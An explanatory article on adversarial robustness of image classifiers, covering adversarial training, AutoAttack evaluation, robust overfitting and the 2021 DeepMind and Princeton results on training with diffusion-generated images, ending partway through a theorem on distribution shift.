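# Training on generated images to make classifiers robust to adversarial attack

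## What is adversarial robustness, and why does it need so much data?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers even when somebody has altered its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into fixed categories such as "ship" or "frog". These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can usually change their answer with an edit too small for a person to notice. The standard defence is to attack the network throughout its training. This works partly, and much better with more images than the usual training sets contain. Between 2021 and 2023, groups at Princeton University, DeepMind and Sea AI Lab found that adding images from a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling its training data, also raised robustness, even when that model had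 learned from the same training set as the classifier.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the attack this way: the attacker starts from an image of one class and looks for a very close image that the network puts in another class. "Very close" means within the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make.

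A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research, contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

The most common budget limits the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number. Researchers usually rescale the colour values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 brightness levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. If a pixel has red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. That gives 17 choices for each of the three values and 4,913 possible colours for the pixel, all of them hard to tell from the original. The attacker can change the other 1,023 pixels by the same amount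 at the same time.

The ℓ2 norm measures the overall size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker move every colour value by only 2.3 levels, or a single value by 127. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the two budgets allow rather different attacks.

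Neither norm matches how people perceive images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A network that withstands them may still fail on a rotated or recoloured picture. Researchers still use these norms because they are simple and everyone can test against the same ones.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

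Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. The model collection that Croce and colleagues maintain includes an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. It is a WideResNet, the architecture family that most of these experiments use. WRN-28-10 means a WideResNet with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width.

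An image should count towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under every perturbation within the budget. Checking this exactly is computationally intractable for large networks, so researchers run the best attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower the figure. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which somebody has proved that no attack within the budget succeeds, gives a lower bound. One way to get such proofs is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a theorem gives an ℓ2 distance within which no perturbation can change it. Certificates tend to understate robustness considerably, and nearly all the headline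 numbers in this field come from running attacks.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make its average loss L, a measure of error, as small as possible on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for parameters that keep this loss low. Adversarial training alternates between the two, so each training step uses images attacked against the network's current parameters.

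Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the attack climbs towards a solution by projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Suppose a colour value was originally 120 and earlier steps have raised it to 127. The gradient shows whether raising it slightly more would increase or lower the loss. If it would increase the loss, a step size α of 2 levels moves the value to 129. That is 9 levels from the original, over the budget of 8, so the projection Π brings it back to 128. If it would lower the loss, the value moves to 125, which is within the budget. Each step updates all 3,072 values in the image at once. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps per image, starting from a random point within the budget, before each parameter update.

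Their network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step version of the attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. They also found that robustness requires larger networks, because a boundary that keeps a box of perturbed images on the correct side has to be more complex than one that only separates the images themselves. A small network trained against a strong attack sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

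The loss of clean accuracy prompted a second version of the method. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on clean images. The other, the boundary error, covers images that the network gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

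$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the output f(x) on the clean image and the output f(x′) on the attacked one, and the weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. On a small network, raising that weight from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The second term does not contain the label y, which became important later.

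Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points.

### Measuring robustness: AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, a weak attack makes a defence look good, and for years many defences looked good for that reason. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD. Its fixed step size suits only some networks. In addition, when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of PGD's usual loss, the cross-entropy, becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A defence can therefore appear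 to resist PGD merely by scaling up its output scores, without changing any of its decisions.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one of them using a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published deterministic models, and for all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 models it was more than ten points lower, including one defence that fell from a reported 31.4% to 0.00%.

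RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model collection, made AutoAttack the standard test. Its maintainers run the test themselves, with CIFAR-10 perturbations of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and assume the attacker knows the whole network. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because Croce and colleagues judged that such designs mostly hinder attacks without adding much robustness. They also accept outside attacks that lower a model's score further. The leaderboard marks entries trained on extra data, which gives them a clear advantage.

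### Robust overfitting

The first strong hint that adversarial training runs short of data came from its learning curves. Deep networks normally keep improving on new images, or at least hold steady, even when they train for so long that they fit their training images almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test set. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, also appeared on the other datasets they tried. It was most severe on ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs, where robust accuracy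 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The simplest fix is to stop training early and keep the network from the point where it performed best. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, which suggests that much of the apparent progress from newer algorithms had come from when training was stopped. (Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set, which slightly inflates the best result; a separate validation set avoids this.) They then tried standard remedies for overfitting. None of penalties on large weights, cutout (which blanks out a patch of each image) or mixup (which blends pairs of images) beat early stopping. The only partial exception was adding new, unlabelled images. Test performance then varied considerably between epochs (passes through the data), but at some epochs the network was more robust than with early stopping alone.

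### Why robust learning can need more samples

Two years earlier, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had proposed an explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fully fitted the attacked training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, a gap of about 50 points, even though it generalised well on clean images. They asked whether some learning problems require more examples when an attacker is present, and proved that a very simple one does.

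The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each data point is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on yθ\*. The vector θ\* has length √d, so a typical coordinate carries a signal of about 1. The noise in each coordinate is much larger, on the order of d^(1/4). For ordinary learning, one labelled example is still enough. Multiplying it by its label gives the weights of a linear classifier whose error is, with high probability, at most 1%. Each coordinate is nearly useless on its own, but the classifier adds up d of them and the noise mostly cancels.

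The same sum works against the learner when an attacker may shift every coordinate by ε. The weights from one example consist mostly of noise. In a clean test this noise is unrelated to the noise in the new point, so it averages out. But the attacker knows the weights and can push each coordinate in the harmful direction, so the small pushes add up. Their total is roughly ε × d × (noise per weight), against a useful signal of about d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the signal outweighs the pushes once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice. They also proved the harder converse, that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm, linear or not and with any amount of computing power, has an expected robust error of practically one half, no better than always giving the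 same answer.

The number of examples required therefore grows with the dimension of the input. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, while ordinary learning in the same model needs a single example. The theorem shows that a dataset can be large enough for accuracy but far too small for robustness, even when the algorithm is not at fault. It does not show that CIFAR-10 is 55 times too small, because the theorem's constants are unspecified and photographs are not drawn from two Gaussian distributions.

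The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to ±1 removes the perturbation and needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Schmidt and colleagues took this as a reason why robustness had been so much easier to achieve on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for similar simple models, additional examples can at first widen the difference in test error between robust and standard classifiers.

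### Half a million images without labels

Labelling is usually the expensive part of collecting more data, but in 2019 several groups noticed at about the same time that improving robustness requires few extra labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divided the robust error into an accuracy part, which requires labels, and a stability part, which requires only that the classifier's prediction stay the same under perturbation. Unlabelled images can be used to train the stability part, just as they can be used for the second term of TRADES. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones gave.

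Later work built on the version by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They first trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Such a classifier has no robustness, but it classifies about 96% of clean images correctly, which makes it accurate enough to label new images. Labels produced this way are called pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues then trained a second network on the original and pseudo-labelled images together, using a TRADES-style loss.

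The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows things outside the ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained another classifier with an eleventh category for "none of these". They discarded anything close to a CIFAR-10 test image and used the classifier's scores to pick 50,000 images for each class, or 500,000 in total.

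Under the researchers' own attacks, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for TRADES. Both figures were lower when later tested with AutoAttack, but most of the gap remained. These scores date from 2020 or earlier, and later models have surpassed them.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as first reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
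| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 45.8% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues (early stopping) | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues (500,000 extra images) | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |

The extra photographs raised robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.53%, and also raised clean accuracy. A bigger network cannot explain the gain, since Carmon and colleagues used a WRN-28-10 and the TRADES model was a deeper WRN-34-10. The images also do not provide robustness by themselves, since ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

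On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true ones. At a budget of 4/255, the core training set of 73,000 images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels gave 86.0%, and the same images with their true labels gave 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns, though the team warned that tuning problems blurred the trend. Robustness still improved noticeably when only half of the added images were relevant to the ten classes. Adding altered copies of the existing training images did essentially nothing for robustness, even with augmentation schemes that clearly improve ordinary accuracy.

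Unlabelled photographs thus worked when enough suitable ones were available. For CIFAR-10, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew because it contained offensive images, as Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. By then, the best method reached 65.87% robust accuracy with the extra photographs and 57.14% without them. Generated images offered another way to close that gap.

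### GANs, diffusion models and FID

One of the two kinds of image generator relevant here is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is a real photograph or a generated one. Training makes the discriminator better at telling them apart and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator errs more often. (The word "adversarial" refers to this competition, not to adversarial examples.) A trained GAN makes images quickly because each takes a single pass through the generator. Its typical weakness is limited variety, since a generator can do well in training by producing only a few convincing kinds of frog.

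A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. For training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise η,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta ,$$

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so that late versions are almost pure noise. The network learns to estimate η from the noisy image. To create a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats. The DDPM, or denoising diffusion probabilistic model, of 2020 took a thousand such steps. EDM, a 2022 redesign of the noise levels and the sampling procedure, made better images in a few dozen. Every training image contributes to the denoising loss, so a diffusion model has less room than a GAN to ignore part of its data.

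The usual score for both is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard image-recognition network called Inception converts each real and each generated image into a list of 2,048 features. FID summarises each of the two sets by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

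with r for real and g for generated. Lower is better, and zero means that the two summaries coincide. Blurry images raise the score and so does missing variety, which makes FID a convenient single number but also means that it cannot separate the two faults. It is blind to copying as well: a generator that merely reproduced its training photographs would score close to zero against them, while giving a classifier nothing that it did not already have.

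## What did the first experiments with generated images find?

Two research groups ran the first experiments independently in 2021 and got their best results with images from a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, a million generated images raised robust accuracy by about six percentage points, and a hundred million raised it by about nine, enough to match the best networks trained on extra photographs. Earlier tests of generated images as training data had given little reason to expect such gains.

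### Low expectations

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, had run the best-known of those tests, on ordinary classifiers without any attacks. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on these images, and tested it on real photographs. With images from BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time, accuracy fell from 73.09% to 42.65%. The classifier misclassified every test photograph of a balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula. On CIFAR-10, images from a GAN of the same family lowered accuracy from 92.58% to 71.87%.

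Adding generated images to the photographs, rather than replacing the photographs with them, hardly helped either. In the best case, the share of test images whose correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses rose by about 0.2 points, and most of the generated sets lowered it. FID did not predict these failures. When Ravuri and Vinyals varied how much variety BigGAN-deep traded for realism, FID had almost no correlation with classifier accuracy. Many researchers concluded that generated images looked convincing but were too alike to train good classifiers.

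### Three papers from two groups

A DeepMind team in London published first, on 2 March 2021, with *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). It covers two ways of enlarging a training set: altering existing images and generating new ones. The team later split it into two papers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2021. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) covers altered images, while *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) followed in October with larger experiments on generated ones.

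In April, a Princeton group with co-authors at Caltech and Purdue published its own version, *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021). The group calls the DeepMind work concurrent and regards the agreement between two independent projects as a sign that the approach is important. The October paper continues the March work, so it is not a third independent confirmation.

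### The recipe

Both groups followed the same five steps, with different choices along the way.

Rebuffi and colleagues started with a generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For the main results, they used a DDPM that other researchers had trained and released. They checked with its developers that it had been trained on no other images, since a generator trained on a larger collection would have indirectly brought in outside data.

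The DeepMind team then generated a million images, 100,000 for each class. In March it generated five million and kept those that an ordinary classifier scored highest for each class. Sehwag and colleagues gathered 15 million and kept the 10 million that a second network was least able to distinguish from real photographs. This selection made little difference to their larger network, which reached 60.6% robust accuracy with the selected images and 60.3% with 10 million picked at random. Generating a million images took almost 24 hours on a machine with four graphics cards. At that rate, the hundred million images of the October paper would have taken more than three months.

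The DDPM produces images without labels, so the third step was to label them with a non-robust classifier, as Carmon and colleagues had done with web photographs. The DeepMind labeller was 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set and the Princeton one 99.0%. The labels did not need to be this accurate. When Gowal and colleagues used a labeller with only 74.47% accuracy, a WRN-70-16 trained on its labels still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier network without extra data.

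The fourth step combines the two sets of images in one loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,\hat{y}(x))\Big]$$

The first term is the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues on real images x with their true labels y. The second is the same loss on generated images with their pseudo-labels ŷ(x). The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of real data. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting α = 0 trains the network only on generated images.

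Rebuffi and colleagues usually set α to 0.3 by putting three photographs in each batch for every seven generated images, so a batch of 1,024 contained about 307 photographs and 717 generated images. Because there are far fewer photographs, each would appear about 120 times over the 19,000 or so batches of a standard DeepMind run, while each of a million generated images would appear about 14 times. Sehwag and colleagues filled each batch with equal numbers of photographs and generated images and applied the weight in the loss instead. They tried ten values and found that 0.4 gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. Their training took twice as long as the baseline, however many generated images they had.

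The last step is adversarial training on both real and generated images. Both groups used ten-step PGD attacks, and the DeepMind team used the TRADES loss. The finished classifier does not use the generator, so it runs at its usual speed.

### Augmentation, weight averaging and robust overfitting

The March paper began with robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues had found no benefit from altered training images beyond that of early stopping, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that such images do help if the final network uses an average of the parameters from many training steps. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ′, and updates it after every step:

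$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, the average mainly reflects the networks from the last thousand steps or so. It behaves rather like a vote among those networks, which works best when they are equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting undermines this because the later networks are worse than the earlier ones.

CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, prevents that decline. CutMix and weight averaging together raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 57.14% to 60.07% without any generated images. The NeurIPS paper on augmentation by Rebuffi and colleagues adds evidence for the voting explanation by reporting that networks from different points in training had the same overall accuracy but differed in which images they classified correctly.

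Even so, a large gap remained between these networks and those trained on extra photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that altered images stay too close to their originals. They took 10,000 images from each method and used a network's feature space to find each one's nearest neighbour among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other images from the same method. For CutMix, 84% of the nearest neighbours were training images and only 4% were test images. For the DDPM, 22% were training images, 20% were test images and the rest were other generated images. If the DDPM had copied its training set, its images would have had far more training neighbours than test neighbours. The result depends on how well the feature space measures similarity, but it is consistent with the training results.

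The team then compared the DDPM with two other generators, a BigGAN and VDVAE, which learns to compress images into a code and to decode new ones. Test robust accuracy still fell after the learning rate cut with BigGAN or VDVAE images, but held steady with DDPM images, as it did with 500,000 real photographs. At the best share of real data for each generator, a WRN-28-10 gained 1.55 points from BigGAN, 1.07 from VDVAE and 6.29 from the DDPM.

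On the larger WRN-70-16, DDPM images alone gave 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised this to 64.20%. The gains from the two methods partly overlap, since DDPM images alone added 6.44 points and CutMix alone added 2.93, but together they added only 7.06. On the WRN-28-10, adding CutMix to DDPM images did not improve robustness further, and Rebuffi and colleagues concluded that the combination is most useful on larger networks.

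### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The DeepMind experiments used networks of three sizes. All figures below are robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries to push each image into every wrong class in turn. The photographs are the 500,000 that Carmon and colleagues selected from 80 Million Tiny Images.

| Network | Parameters | Original images only | + 1 million generated | + 100 million generated | + 500,000 photographs |
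|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 50.64% | – | 58.50% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% | 63.05% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% | 65.87% |

These gains are far larger than the variation between training runs. The standard deviation across ten WRN-28-10 networks trained without generated images was 0.39 points.

A million generated images gave about three quarters of the improvement that 500,000 photographs gave. Only the set of 100 million matched the photographs, so a generated image helps much less than a new photograph. Gowal and colleagues also trained the networks on that larger set for 2,000 epochs instead of 400, so it is impossible to tell how much of the last two or three points came from the extra images and how much from the longer training. The two changes are partly linked, because a network needs longer training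 to see more images. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as elsewhere in their work, 2,000 epochs amount to 100 million views, so the network saw each generated image at most once on average.

The 66.10% roughly matched the best results from training on extra photographs. It was higher than the score of every entry on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, including those trained on extra photographs, but the same team had reached 66.56% in March by combining the photographs with CutMix. The leading entry with photographs also had a higher clean accuracy, 91.10% against 88.74% for the network trained on generated images.

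Perhaps the oddest result was that a classifier trained only on generated images was more robust than one trained only on real images. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 only on DDPM images, and it reached 58.43% robust accuracy on real test photographs. The same architecture reached 54.44% when trained only on the 50,000 real images, which were also the generator's only training data.

Sehwag and colleagues obtained similar results with their own code, labeller and selection of images. Their WRN-34-10 reached 60.6%, close to the 60.73% of DeepMind's slightly smaller WRN-28-10, and their ResNet-18 rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. They report a gain of 7.5 points on the WRN-34-10, measured from the 53.1% of the original 2019 TRADES network. By 2021, other researchers had brought the same architecture to 56.17% without extra data, and the gain over that result is about 4.4 points. DeepMind's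 comparison on the WRN-28-10 gives a better estimate of the effect of a million generated images, about six points, because one team trained both networks.

### Other datasets and the ℓ2 norm

Both groups repeated the experiment under the ℓ2 norm and on other datasets. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has only 500. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which Sehwag and colleagues reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and sorted into four classes by whether the person was male and whether they were smiling. Each row of the table compares networks of the same architecture trained without and with DDPM images.

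| Dataset and budget | Group | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Gowal and colleagues | 90.90% → 90.83% | 74.50% → 78.31% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Sehwag and colleagues | 88.5% → 90.8% | 73.7% → 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 60.86% → 60.46% | 30.03% → 33.49% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Sehwag and colleagues | 58.4% → 65.9% | 27.8% → 31.2% |
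| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Gowal and colleagues | 92.87% → 94.15% | 56.83% → 60.90% |
| CelebA, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Sehwag and colleagues | 82.4% → 84.8% | 60.2% → 63.4% |

Robust accuracy rose by three to four points in every row, less than on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. The size of the gain again depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-100, the best published defence that Sehwag and colleagues compared with their method had 29.3% robust accuracy and 60.6% clean accuracy. At the same clean accuracy, their network reached 30.5% robust accuracy, a gain of only 1.2 points. On CelebA, the gain fell from 3.2 points to 1.5 when they used TRADES for both networks.

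CIFAR-100 is also a harder test of the method. Gowal and colleagues labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier that was only 79.98% accurate on CIFAR-100, so many of the labels were probably wrong. Robust accuracy still rose by more than three percentage points.

### Smaller networks and clean accuracy

Before 2021, a common way to gain a few points of robustness was to train a much larger network. Generated images could replace some of that size. Sehwag and colleagues used them to train a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, and reached 55.7% robust accuracy. A WRN-34-20 trained without generated images reached 53.4%, despite having 16 times as many parameters. With a hundred million generated images, DeepMind's ResNet-18 reached 58.50% and passed the previous record of 57.14%, held by a WRN-70-16 about 24 times its size. A smaller network is useful in practice because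 it needs less computation every time somebody uses it, while the images have to be generated only once. Size still helped, since a WRN-70-16 that was also trained with a hundred million generated images was 7.6 points ahead of the ResNet-18.

Clean accuracy often rose as well, even though it usually trades off against robustness. It rose from 84.9% to 87.0% for Sehwag and colleagues' WRN-34-10. For DeepMind's WRN-70-16, it rose from 85.29% to 86.94% with a million generated images and to 88.74% with a hundred million. But in DeepMind's results for CIFAR-100 and for the ℓ2 norm, clean accuracy fell slightly while robust accuracy rose. Gowal and colleagues also found that images from StyleGAN2, a newer GAN, raised clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points, compared with 2.05 for DDPM images, but improved robustness less.

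To see how the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training depends on the amount of data, Sehwag and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on between 2,000 and 10 million StyleGAN images, with and without adversarial training. With few images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy considerably. The loss shrank as the number of images grew, and on an easier problem with only two classes, cars and trucks, it almost disappeared. This suggests that part of the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from a shortage of data. To limit computation, they used only a four-step PGD attack in these runs, so the networks may be less robust than they appear.

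### Checks for gradient masking

A jump of several points in robust accuracy is suspicious because earlier defences had often achieved such gains by gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker, for example by making the loss flat or erratic around each image. Defences based on generative models had a particularly poor record. Several, such as Defense-GAN, used a generator to clean up each input before classifying it, and attacks designed specifically against them broke most of them. The 2021 recipe avoids this weakness in principle, because the attacker faces only an ordinary network whose gradients are all available. However, training could still have made the network itself mask its gradients.

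Gowal and colleagues tested for this by recording robust accuracy after each stage of AutoAttack. For their best WRN-70-16, the first version of PGD left 68.46% of test images correctly classified. The second, which targets particular wrong classes, reduced this to 66.13%. FAB caused the network to misclassify two more of the 10,000 images, and the gradient-free Square Attack added none. If there had been many adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks couldn't find, Square Attack's random search should have found some of them. Combining AutoAttack's PGD versions with MultiTargeted gave almost the same final figure, 66.10%.

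Rebuffi and colleagues had run further checks in March on slightly earlier networks. In one, they increased the perturbation budget from zero to 64/255, eight times the usual limit, and robust accuracy fell steadily. If the networks had masked gradients, accuracy might have stayed high even for changes large enough to ruin the image. In another, they gave PGD between 5 and 1,000 steps. Measured robust accuracy stopped falling after about 50 steps, which indicates that the attack had enough steps. They also plotted the loss around two test images, along the direction of the strongest attack and a random direction, and found smooth surfaces. Two images are very few, and the team said that such plots are hard to interpret further.

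Sehwag and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack and submitted them to RobustBench. They also measured certified robust accuracy, and training on generated images raised it too.

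## When does robustness learned on generated images carry over to real ones?

Generators differ in how robust their images make a classifier on real photographs. Gowal and colleagues found that a WRN-28-10 trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy on real photographs, while the same network trained only on BigGAN images reached 43.34%. To explain such differences, Sehwag and colleagues proposed a theory that robustness carries over when the distribution of generated images is close enough to that of real ones. They also devised a way to estimate this closeness from samples. Their estimate correctly ranked seven generators by how much robustness their images gave a classifier, which FID failed to do.

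### Training robustness and two penalties

The theory is about average robustness, which is the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

Here h is the classifier, D is the distribution of images x with labels y, and d is a distance such as the ℓ∞ norm. The infimum is the distance from x to the closest x′ that h does not label y. An image that h already misclassifies contributes zero.

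Now suppose somebody trains h on a finite set S of generated images. S is a sample from the generator's whole distribution, the proxy distribution D̃. The average robustness of h on real images is then at least

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,S)}_{\text{training robustness}}-\underbrace{\big|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,S)\big|}_{\text{generalization penalty}}-\underbrace{\big|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)\big|}_{\text{distribution-shift penalty}}$$

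The generalization penalty is the difference in the classifier's robustness between its training images and new images from the same generator. The distribution-shift penalty is the difference in its robustness between generated images and real ones.

Adversarial training on real photographs has no distribution-shift penalty, but its generalization penalty is large because 50,000 images are too few. A generator can supply unlimited images, which shrinks the generalization penalty but not the distribution-shift penalty, because the latter depends on the generator itself. Generated images are therefore worth using when they reduce the generalization penalty by more than the distribution-shift penalty they introduce.

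### Conditional Wasserstein distance and Theorem 1

Sehwag and colleagues wanted a limit on the distribution-shift penalty that depends only on the two distributions and holds for any classifier. They used the conditional Wasserstein distance, or cwd. Imagine pairing every real frog with a generated frog so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance for frogs, and cwd is its average over all classes:

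$$\mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim J}\,d(x,\tilde x)\Big]$$

J ranges over all ways of pairing real images of class y with generated images of class y. Theorem 1 states that if every class is equally common in both distributions, then for every classifier h

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}_d(h,D)\big|\le \mathrm{cwd}_d(D,\tilde D).$$

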